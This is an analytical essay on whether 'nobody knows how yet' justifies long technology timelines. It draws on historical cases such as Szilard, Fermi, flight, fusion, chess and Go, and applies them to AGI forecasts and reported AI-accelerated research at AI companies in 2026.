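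Rutherford may not have believed the wider claim. The historian John Jenkin argued in *Physics in Perspective* in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy, and that he deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unleash the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. That fear gave him a motive, but it doesn't establish that he acted on it in Leicester, and the part about protons can be explained without it. If Jenkin is right, the episode isn't evidence of how well Rutherford forecast. It would still support Ord's narrower point that we can't always safely rely on leading experts' public assurances.

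The remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. While waiting to cross Southampton Row that September, he thought of using neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because neutrons have no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, each reaction would set off two more, creating a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Ord dates the idea to the morning after the speech, but says in a footnote that there is some debate about the exact timing and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

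Rutherford's speech helped to cause Szilard's idea, so the one-night gap between them is a poor guide to how close the discovery had been beforehand. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that this connection makes Rutherford's error less surprising. A commenter replied that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, and that this only shows how unpredictable such things are. That seems right, but if Szilard had not been annoyed, he or somebody else might have had the idea a month or several years later, and we can't tell which from the story.

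Szilard's method was also incomplete, because he didn't know which element would behave in this way. He searched for one for five years. According to his taped reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, late in 1938 testing the metal indium, and found an ordinary explanation for its odd behaviour. He then gave up, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make it work.

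That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were completing the work that showed uranium undergoes nuclear fission, splitting when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard about it from his friend Eugene Wigner in January, before his own letter had reached the Admiralty. He saw at once that the fragments should give off neutrons. On 26 January he sent a telegram to keep the patent.

Szilard's letter is better evidence than Wright's recollection. Szilard had the central idea before almost anyone and wanted it to succeed, yet he gave up less than four years before the first reactor ran, in a dated letter that would have forfeited his patent. He was reporting that he did not see how to do it, not predicting a date, and he was as well placed to see how as anyone alive.

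### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard is also the source for the story about Fermi. Early in 1939, when both men were in New York, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. He asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, in which case a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what "remote possibility" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

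Yudkowsky describes this as Fermi being 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number is consistent with Fermi's ten per cent, but the tone is different. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. He was soon setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard later explained that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. So Fermi may have said "remote" partly because he thought a careful scientist should talk that way.

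Yudkowsky also wrote that about a year later Fermi put net power from fission fifty years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky said he had not kept the citation, and Szilard's account of 1939 includes the ten per cent figure but not the fifty years. Despite its similarity to Wilbur Wright's remark, Fermi's would be better left out of the argument until someone finds a source.

Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that things given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and that nobody can tell whether Fermi was well calibrated without a fair sample of his other predictions. A commenter replied that the exact figure hardly matters. Four years before he ran the first reactor, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed to judge the question.

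Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's separate experiment found them too. But nobody yet knew how to arrange the uranium so that enough neutrons would survive to keep the reaction going. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe how he and Fermi spent months on a mixture of uranium and water, believing it would work, until the physicist George Placzek told them it wouldn't. In July Szilard calculated that graphite looked very promising as a replacement for water.

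Anderson, who worked with them, dates the first reactor in a later account to 2 December 1942, just under four years after the discovery of fission and about three years and five months after Szilard's calculation. By then, Fermi could predict how the pile would behave. In an account of that morning from Argonne, the national laboratory that grew out of the project, he checks at each stage how far the pile is from a self-sustaining reaction and finds it behaving exactly as he had predicted.

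In March 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his co-workers reported in *Nature* that uranium gives off neutrons. Outsiders could read this, but later work gradually became secret. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes of their own, yet even Harry Truman did not hear about the American bomb while he was vice-president. Most people's surprise in August 1945 is therefore weak evidence about other technologies, unless somebody is developing those in secret too.

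### A century in which the sceptics were right

Accounts of the Wright brothers usually begin in 1901, but George Cayley, an English landowner and engineer, had engraved the outline of a modern aeroplane on a silver disc in 1799. His design had fixed wings for lift, separate propulsion and a tail. He published the theory in 1809 and 1810 and later built gliders that carried people. But for most of the century, nobody knew of an engine that was both light and powerful enough. In 1840, a sceptic would have been right to say that nobody knew how to power such a machine and to expect a long wait.

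Suppose a sceptic had made the same forecast on the first day of every year from 1800 to 1903.

| Forecast, repeated every year | Times right | Times wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No powered flight this year | 103 | 1 |
| None in the next ten years | 94 | 10 |
| None in the next fifty years | 54 | 50 |

A sceptic who looked only one year ahead was almost always right, but one who looked fifty years ahead was right barely more than half the time. This pattern isn't specific to aeroplanes. Anyone who says "not within fifty years" every year until a technology arrives will be wrong exactly fifty times, if the wait is at least that long. A longer wait only adds to the number of times they were right. So every technology that arrived after a long wait was preceded by decades of confident forecasts that turned out wrong, which makes embarrassing quotations easy to find.

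### Fusion

Controlled fusion is the best-known counterexample. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the sun. By 1951 physicists understood the reaction and had proposed machines to control it. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, showing that people could release this energy on a large scale. To get electricity from fusion, physicists had to hold a gas at around a hundred million degrees, away from any wall, for long enough to get more energy out than they put in.

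In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades". Three years later John Cockcroft, the director of a British laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons detected from its fusion machine, ZETA, came from nuclei fusing in the heat of the gas. The researchers had to withdraw the claim within months, because the neutrons came from a few fast-moving nuclei and the gas as a whole was much too cool.

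The main problem was that hot gas in a magnetic field wriggles and leaks in ways the early designers had not foreseen. Soviet physicists made a big advance in 1968 with a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, but even the best tokamaks produced less fusion power than it took to heat the gas. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

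Lack of money also held fusion back. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan with several levels of funding. At the highest level they expected a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and at roughly the existing level they expected never to get one. Congress later gave the programme even less. Defenders of fusion reasonably cite this when people laugh at the old dates. But forecasting a date requires forecasting the funding too, and the optimists of the 1950s were wrong about the physics before funding became the obstacle.

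Fusion research has made real progress recently. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from a similar shot, although its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid each time. The international ITER project in France plans, under its 2024 schedule, to begin research operations in 2034 and use its full fuel mixture from 2039, but it will not generate electricity. Private companies hope to move faster. In 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming for a net energy gain in 2027 and a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s, while Helion had started work on a plant that it said would supply Microsoft from 2028. No fusion power station has opened yet, so a sceptic who predicted at the start of every year from 1955 to 2006 that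 none would open in the next twenty years would have been right all fifty-two times.

It is less clear that fusion supports the missing-method argument. The sceptics were right about the date, but the leading researchers in the 1950s thought they broadly knew how to do it, and underestimated how much they still had to find out. It helps to separate the date when somebody knew the principle from the date when they had a design that would work.

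| | Principle | Workable design | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799 | 1902 | 1903 |
| Nuclear reactor | 1933 | 1939 | 1942 |
| Fusion power station | by 1951 | not yet demonstrated | none so far |

The wait from principle to success was 104 years for flight and nine for nuclear energy, and has been more than seventy-five for fusion. The two known waits from workable design to success were about one year for flight and three for nuclear energy, though the dates of the designs are matters of judgement. Bhabha's forecast of twenty years would have been generous if fusion researchers had already had a workable design in 1955, but they had only the principle. "We know how in principle" is therefore weak support for an early date, since it was true of flight for a century before anyone succeeded.

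### Why the stories cannot give a rate

Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same small set of cases. *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests that they may have taken the cases from one another or from a shared source, and that whoever first chose them may have done so because they made the point. This is a selection effect. People retell stories about experts who said "not for fifty years" and were wrong within two, but not about experts who were right, who have usually died before anyone can check their forecasts.

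Suppose experts have made a thousand confident forecasts that some technology is far away. If 99% of the forecasts were right, ten failed, and if only 1% were right, 990 failed. A writer could find four failures to cite in either case, so four hand-picked examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Four failures in a random sample of four would be strong evidence. The chance of that result is about 96% if experts are right 1% of the time, and less than one in a hundred million if they are right 99% of the time.

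An expert's "I don't see how" does not guarantee a long wait, and a single sound case, such as Szilard's letter to the Admiralty, is enough to show this. The well-known stories cannot show that such waits are usually short, or even that one in ten is.

People forget correct forecasts that something won't happen, and Newcomb's 1901 article contains an example. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Supporters of the idea ridiculed the scientists who called it absurd. Newcomb sided with the scientists, comparing the scheme to raising the tide in New York Harbor with explosives, and they were right. He was also right that nobody was about to learn how to switch off gravity. Hardly anyone quotes him on either subject.

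People who argue for long timelines choose their cases too. Fusion is famous because it is so late, and an equally difficult project that finished on schedule would not have become a standard example. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, noticed the same habit in arguments about long-range forecasting. People who think it feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, and those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

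## Who does not know how, and with which tools

The forecasters in these stories had very different amounts of information. Szilard knew as much about chain reactions as anyone alive, while Newcomb had missed most of the recent news about flight. Either could have said "nobody knows how to do it", which people use to make three different claims:

- I don't know how to do it.
- No published work explains how to do it.
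- Nobody anywhere knows how to do it.

People who say "we don't know how to do it yet" can check what they know themselves and, with a lot of reading, what has been published, but they can't check what everyone in the world knows. Their argument for long timelines depends on that, because a technology arrives once somebody has the method, whether or not they have heard about it. In November 1942, almost any physicist could truthfully have said that no journal explained how to build a reactor, while Fermi's team was already stacking the graphite for one.

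Published papers can also imply results that nobody has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The other reported that fish oil had roughly the opposite effects on blood. Nobody had connected the two, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea that fish oil might help. A year earlier, nobody knew of this possible treatment, but finding it only required one person to read both sets of papers.

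### The best knowledge in a field and the average

Yudkowsky argued in his fire alarm essay that timing depends on the best knowledge in a field, because the people who know the most succeed first. Most experts have average knowledge, so their sense of being stuck is weak evidence about the date.

A field can succeed much sooner than any one group in it should expect to. If a hundred research groups each have an independent 1% chance of success in any year, any one group should expect to wait a hundred years. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Members of a typical group can therefore be right about their own prospects and still be badly wrong if they use the same hundred years as a forecast for the field.

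Real groups aren't independent, and often they all lack the same thing. Everyone who wanted to fly in 1840 lacked a light, powerful engine, and a hundred more wing designers would hardly have shortened the wait. The best group knows much more than the average group mainly when groups are trying different approaches, or when one group has something it keeps from the rest.

Yudkowsky thought that outsiders should deliberately allow for techniques they have never heard of, and that few do. He also gave a significant probability to a secret project building AGI, with people outside it seeing little sign of AGI until it is finished.

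### How much outsiders can learn from silence

Constantin correctly replies that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. How weak depends on v, the chance that outsiders would have seen something by now if success were near. Outsiders see nothing with probability 1 − v if success is near and, if we ignore false alarms, with probability 1 if it is distant. So seeing nothing is 1/(1 − v) times as likely when success is distant as when it is near.

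Here is what silence does to the beliefs of someone who starts with a 20% chance that success is near.

| Chance that a near success would have been visible | Likelihood ratio in favour of "distant" | Chance that success is near, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.2% |

For an outsider, v depends on whether partial results exist and whether news of them gets out. In the earlier example, partial results came before success four times in five, so for someone who sees all the work in the field, finding none is five times as likely if success is distant as if it is near. An outsider who would hear about partial results only half the time has a v of 40%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

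A lack of reported progress is strong evidence that there has been none in a field where people publish quickly, or where the last stage needs something too big to hide. Constantin was reading conference papers in 2017, when AI companies still published much of their best work, so she had better reason to rely on this evidence than someone reading papers from the same conferences would today.

How late outsiders learn of new methods also matters. If the lead time from finding a method to achieving X is four years and nobody has the method, X is at least four years away. But if outsiders learn of new methods two years late, they know only that nobody had the method two years ago, so they can rule out X only for the next two years. If the delay is as long as the lead time, the lack of a published method does not rule out X at any future date.

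### What the AI companies knew in late 2026

Patel expected the public to get early warning of continual learning because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly. By late 2026 that incentive had weakened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

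Not every unreleased model is so far ahead. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own coding but did not plan to release. The company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than between two of its models earlier in the year.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and thought that help from AI was probably the main reason.

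Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knew useful things about building AI that its competitors did not know and that no one could have learned from published work.

When she wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) was a METR researcher but had not worked on the assessment or seen its full text. She could read one measure of how fast the models were improving, but not the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The assessors themselves did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on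 how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

Sometimes the private and public accounts differed only slightly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In the private one, it put its best estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but it hid how close the company was to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

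The difference between public and internal models mattered more for the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump in otherwise steady progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.) He thought this reading no longer worked once the internal models were added to the graph. So a careful outsider could have been wrong about whether progress was speeding up.

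This doesn't mean that anyone had a method for AGI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quoted METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could happen soon. Those researchers might truthfully have said "we don't know how" too, but they would have had far more information than their readers.

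### What outsiders could still work out

Outsiders could learn a lot about secret work from its visible effects. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Anyone could tell from this that a model capable of such work existed, but not how Anthropic had made it.

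Some people had predicted the speed-up from public evidence. In May, Clark (2026) argued in *Automating AI Research*, mainly from published papers and other public information, that AI research was on its way to full automation. He thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least on a small scale. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, and his private knowledge may have helped him recognize which public evidence mattered.

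In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated the growth in research output from a single public figure, Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work contribute equally in a standard economic model, research output rises with the square root of code output, so eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research. Kwa concluded that research output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him, and one reader objected that easier coding might let people test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

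Revenue is also public, but it is easy to misread. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

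Outsiders drew very different conclusions from METR's report. Cotra reasoned that if AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI had not increased. She guessed that their work was going about ten times faster, close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic staff had given in informal polls.

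Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, found such numbers implausible. He calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to GPT 5.2, an earlier model. He took this to imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which understates the total speed-up because it leaves out whatever GPT 5.2 had already contributed. He also argued that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Outsiders could tell from the published evidence that AI was speeding up the research, but not by how much.

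### Judging future work by today's tools

Even someone who knows everything in a field can get the date wrong by assuming the remaining work will be done with today's tools. Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers who put AGI decades away were making this mistake. Their articles dwelt on how laborious it was to get current systems to work, and he thought their estimates reflected how long AGI felt like it would take with the tools they had.

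To measure how fast the tools were changing, he asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go before one computer science graduate student today could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks back then. The most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression. This is weak evidence, since he didn't know who most of the respondents were.

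He also explained why experience doesn't correct the mistake. Companies don't pay leading researchers to do what a student can do in a week, so leading researchers always find their work hard, however close AGI is.

Improving tools can shorten a job a great deal. Suppose a job would take a team W years at its present speed, and better tools double that speed every d years. The team finishes in d × log₂(1 + 0.693W/d) years. For a job that looks like fifty years of work, this gives:

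| Tools double the team's speed every | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Never | 50 years |
| 10 years | 22 years |
| 5 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 8 years |
| 1 year | 5 years |

Tools don't speed up everything. If the speed of work doubles every two years, but the last five of the fifty years are tests that can't be sped up, the job takes about thirteen years instead of eight.

OpenAI's GPT-2 is a good recent test of Yudkowsky's five years. It was among the most advanced language models in 2019. Training it took about a week on 32 specialised chips and, by Andrej Karpathy's later estimate, cost $43,000. In 2024 he reproduced it in a day for $672. Early in 2026 he trained a model of similar quality in about three hours for $73. Karpathy is much more skilled than most graduate students, but he shared his code, so a student could repeat the work.

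Tasks also become routine for the models themselves. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measurements, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every three and a half months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and its headline figure is for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The tasks that GPT-5, released in 2025, completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed 50% of the time. If both lengths grow at the same rate, a task that models complete 50% of the time will be one they complete 80% of the time about eight months later. But these figures cover only coding, which AI companies have worked especially hard on.

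People's work as a whole has sped up much less. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This multiplier would double about every nineteen months at the past year's rate, and about every three years at the expected rate. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as respondents estimated.

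A more basic objection to using any of this in a forecast is that GPT-2 became cheap to reproduce after OpenAI had shown that it worked and explained how. The missing-method argument is about things nobody has done, and the remaining problems may get harder as fast as the tools get better. For example, fusion researchers have far better computers and magnets than they had in 1955, but they still haven't built a power station.

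Better tools also help with the search for a method, because they let people try more things. The Wrights' wind tunnel let them test far more wing shapes than they could have by building a full-sized glider for each. But how much this speeds up a search depends on how many things people need to try, which nobody knows in advance.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke named two ways experts wrongly dismiss a technology. In a failure of nerve, experts have the relevant facts but don't accept where those facts lead. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the facts they have but don't allow for the vital facts that are still undiscovered.

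Judging future work by today's tools is usually what Clarke called a failure of nerve, which means having the relevant facts but not accepting where they lead. The AI researchers Yudkowsky criticised knew that their tools improved every year, and would have agreed if asked, but they left this out when they estimated the date. Clarke's main example was Newcomb, whose arithmetic about size fits this description because he already accepted Bell's point that builders could change the design. Newcomb's case as a whole fits less well, because he also lacked some of the facts.

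Treating "I don't know how" as "there is nothing to know" is closer to what Clarke called a failure of imagination. His examples included Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody had the method yet, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from the lines in the spectrum of starlight. An outsider to the AI companies is most likely to make a more ordinary mistake, which Clarke did not name separately, of overlooking what somebody else already knows.

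A forecaster who knows about both failures can still get the date wrong. In a chart at the end of the same book, Clarke predicted fusion power for around 1990.

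## Is the missing ability really required?

Newcomb was wrong about flight partly because he thought carrying a man required a new metal or a new force. The missing-method argument similarly assumes that X needs M. This is true only if every possible route to X uses M, including routes nobody has thought of, so showing that every known route uses M isn't enough.

Sometimes physics sets a requirement that every method must meet. An aeroplane of any design, for example, has to produce as much lift as it weighs. Nobody has a comparable law for mental abilities. The usual evidence that a task requires some ability is that people use that ability when they do the task, which shows only that humans do it that way.

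Whether AGI requires the missing ability, M, depends largely on how the forecaster describes it. If M means "whatever AI still lacks", AGI needs M by definition, but "nobody has M" only restates the known fact that nobody has built AGI. If M means something specific, such as learning from as little data as a child does, "nobody has M" is informative, but AGI may not need M. The argument looks strongest when people use the broad meaning to claim that AGI needs M and the specific meaning to claim that nobody has it.

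Doubt about whether AGI needs M also limits how low a forecast can go. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI needs M, and certain that M won't arrive within seven years. If AGI doesn't need M, they think it has a 20% chance of arriving in that time. Their overall forecast is then 10% of 20%, or 2%. To reach Bouchard's 0.1%, they would have to be 99.5% sure that AGI needs M.

### Making something without understanding it

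People can learn to make something long before they understand how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making substances called prostaglandins. A forecaster in 1890 who assumed that chemists had to understand this mechanism before they could make such a drug would have been wrong by about seventy years.

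Machine learning has many similar cases. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes one involving AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and repeatedly varies the best ones. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues found that it did better on mathematical problems when their instructions included encouragement such as "You can do this". "We don't know why," he said, but they could still use the trick. More generally, engineers know how to train a neural network but usually can't explain how the trained network reaches its answers.

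People can succeed without much understanding when each trial takes little time or money and success is easy to recognise. Chemists can test thousands of compounds, and a mathematician can try another prompt in a minute. Fusion researchers spend years building each large machine, so their poor understanding of hot gas delayed them by decades.

### Chess and the feats that come first

Chess is the standard example of a task that turned out not to need the ability people thought it required. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, thought anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell you it was bored with chess and would rather talk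 about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its engineers had worked out with the help of strong players. It could only play chess. Good human players rely on planning and judgement that they also use elsewhere, so the earlier writers had described fairly accurately how people play chess. They hadn't allowed for a machine that could make up for poor judgement by looking at far more positions.

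Yudkowsky has pointed out that we should expect early successes to look like this, because the first feats AI achieves will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose experts expect each of ten feats to take fifty years, and the true times are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 years. The experts are right on average, but after twenty years machines have achieved only the two easiest feats, both decades early. Observers will probably conclude, perhaps correctly, that those two never needed real intelligence.

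This selection effect makes chess weak evidence about the feats that remain. In the example, the other eight take sixty years on average, slightly longer than the experts predicted. Deep Blue disproved one confident claim that an ability was required. Inferring from it that such claims are usually false is the same mistake as inferring from the Wright brothers that waits predicted to be long usually turn out to be short.

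### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, made a much better argument of this kind in 1960. He imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A machine couldn't work this out from grammar and a dictionary, and Bar-Hillel could imagine no method that would let it do so from the nearby words. He concluded that a machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia to translate as well as a good human translator, and he called the idea of giving it one "utterly chimerical".

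He was arguably right that translation of that quality needs knowledge of the world. But programs with little of that knowledge were still useful. From the late 1970s, a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, whose vocabulary is so small that ambiguities like "pen" rarely arise. Good translation of ordinary prose came only with large neural networks, more than half a century after he wrote. Someone who had used his argument only to predict a long wait would have been right.

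He wrongly thought that nobody could meet the need, because he assumed people would have to write the knowledge down in a form a machine could use. Instead, engineers trained networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks learned enough about boxes and pens from it. So even if X does need M, it doesn't follow that M has to be supplied by the method people have in mind. People can reasonably dispute whether a language model really knows anything about playpens, but the translation is correct either way.

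### Go and fairly general methods

After Deep Blue, people who doubted computers turned to Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so checking every possible sequence of moves soon becomes impossible. Nobody could write a good rule for scoring positions either, because strong players judge them largely by feel. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

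It took nineteen years. The sceptics were right that Deep Blue's method wouldn't work and that a program would need something like a player's feel for a position. DeepMind gave AlphaGo this by training neural networks on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself, and combined the networks with a search through possible moves. A later version, AlphaZero, started from the rules alone and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. Engineers had worked around the missing ability in chess, but in Go they produced it, or something close to it, with tools that weren't specific to Go.

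"Something close to it" matters because the resemblance has limits. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used a weakness found by another program to beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15. He slowly encircled its stones, a plan that a decent human player would have noticed. AlphaGo's methods were also only fairly general, because they depend on exact rules, a clear winner and the chance to play millions of games.

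### What Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both done research at MIRI, spent much of a long written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), on the same question about AGI. Demski gave superhuman AI a 50% or 60% chance of arriving by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen, whose essay on when AGI will come has a median of about 2075, gave the AI companies' current work a less than 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. He added that the chance was "obviously >.1%", so even he thought Bouchard's figure was too low.

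Both thought that language models did badly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than people do. Both also thought that a person with all of a model's knowledge could do many things the model couldn't.

Benson-Tilsen thought these were signs of one underlying deficiency. People get many of their ideas "originarily", meaning they form the ideas themselves instead of copying them. A child works out what a chair is and later attaches the word to it. Independently reinventing an idea that others already have also counts. He argued that language models mostly copy concepts from their data. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because mathematicians and scientists publish their results and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed ideas that led there. He concluded that AGI probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet.

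Demski replied that models were a little creative, and cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a label to something it already has. Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from, in which entrants had matched GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen questioned the relevance of this, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski answered that if the design of these networks made them inherently wasteful with data, the entrants should not have been able to reach even GPT-2's level, and that they had done so on small budgets. This inference seems reasonable, but a model that can do research would have to be far more capable than GPT-2.

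Demski also worried about a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Benson-Tilsen, to his credit, named things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those human mathematicians produce, do insightful science on their own, or match 2025 models after training on 300 times less data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.

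### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, offered an argument that doesn't depend on identifying any particular gap. If Benson-Tilsen kept naming shortcomings of language models and Demski kept suggesting plausible fixes, at some point Demski ought to generalise and expect further shortcomings that nobody has named. Mateusz took this pattern from debates about AI safety, where it's a common reply to people who propose a fix for each danger in turn, and he compared it to whack-a-mole.

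The first of Demski's two replies was that safety researchers may not get a second chance after missing a problem, because a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can keep missing problems and trying again, so they don't need a theory that anticipates every one.

This answers the claim that developers need a complete theory of intelligence first. It doesn't help much with predicting the date, which depends on how many shortcomings remain and how long each one takes to fix. Demski later gave a rough rate, based on two big changes in how companies train language models: the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the training on checkable problems behind o1 in 2024. At one change every two years, superhuman AI could arrive by 2030 only if AI started speeding up the research after people had made just one or two more such changes. After working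 through this step by step, Demski lowered his own probability of superhuman AI by 2030 to about 30%.

Benson-Tilsen had a different worry about retrying. Companies find a system's weaknesses mostly with benchmarks, which favour short tasks with clear right answers. They might fix every weakness that benchmarks can detect and still have a system that never forms an idea of its own.

Demski's second reply was that AI doesn't need to close every gap with human intelligence. It only needs the abilities that speed up AI research, and can then help close the rest. The point is sound. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion despite lacking almost every human ability. Mateusz may well be right that unnamed gaps will keep appearing, but each one delays AGI only if the work can't go ahead without the missing ability.

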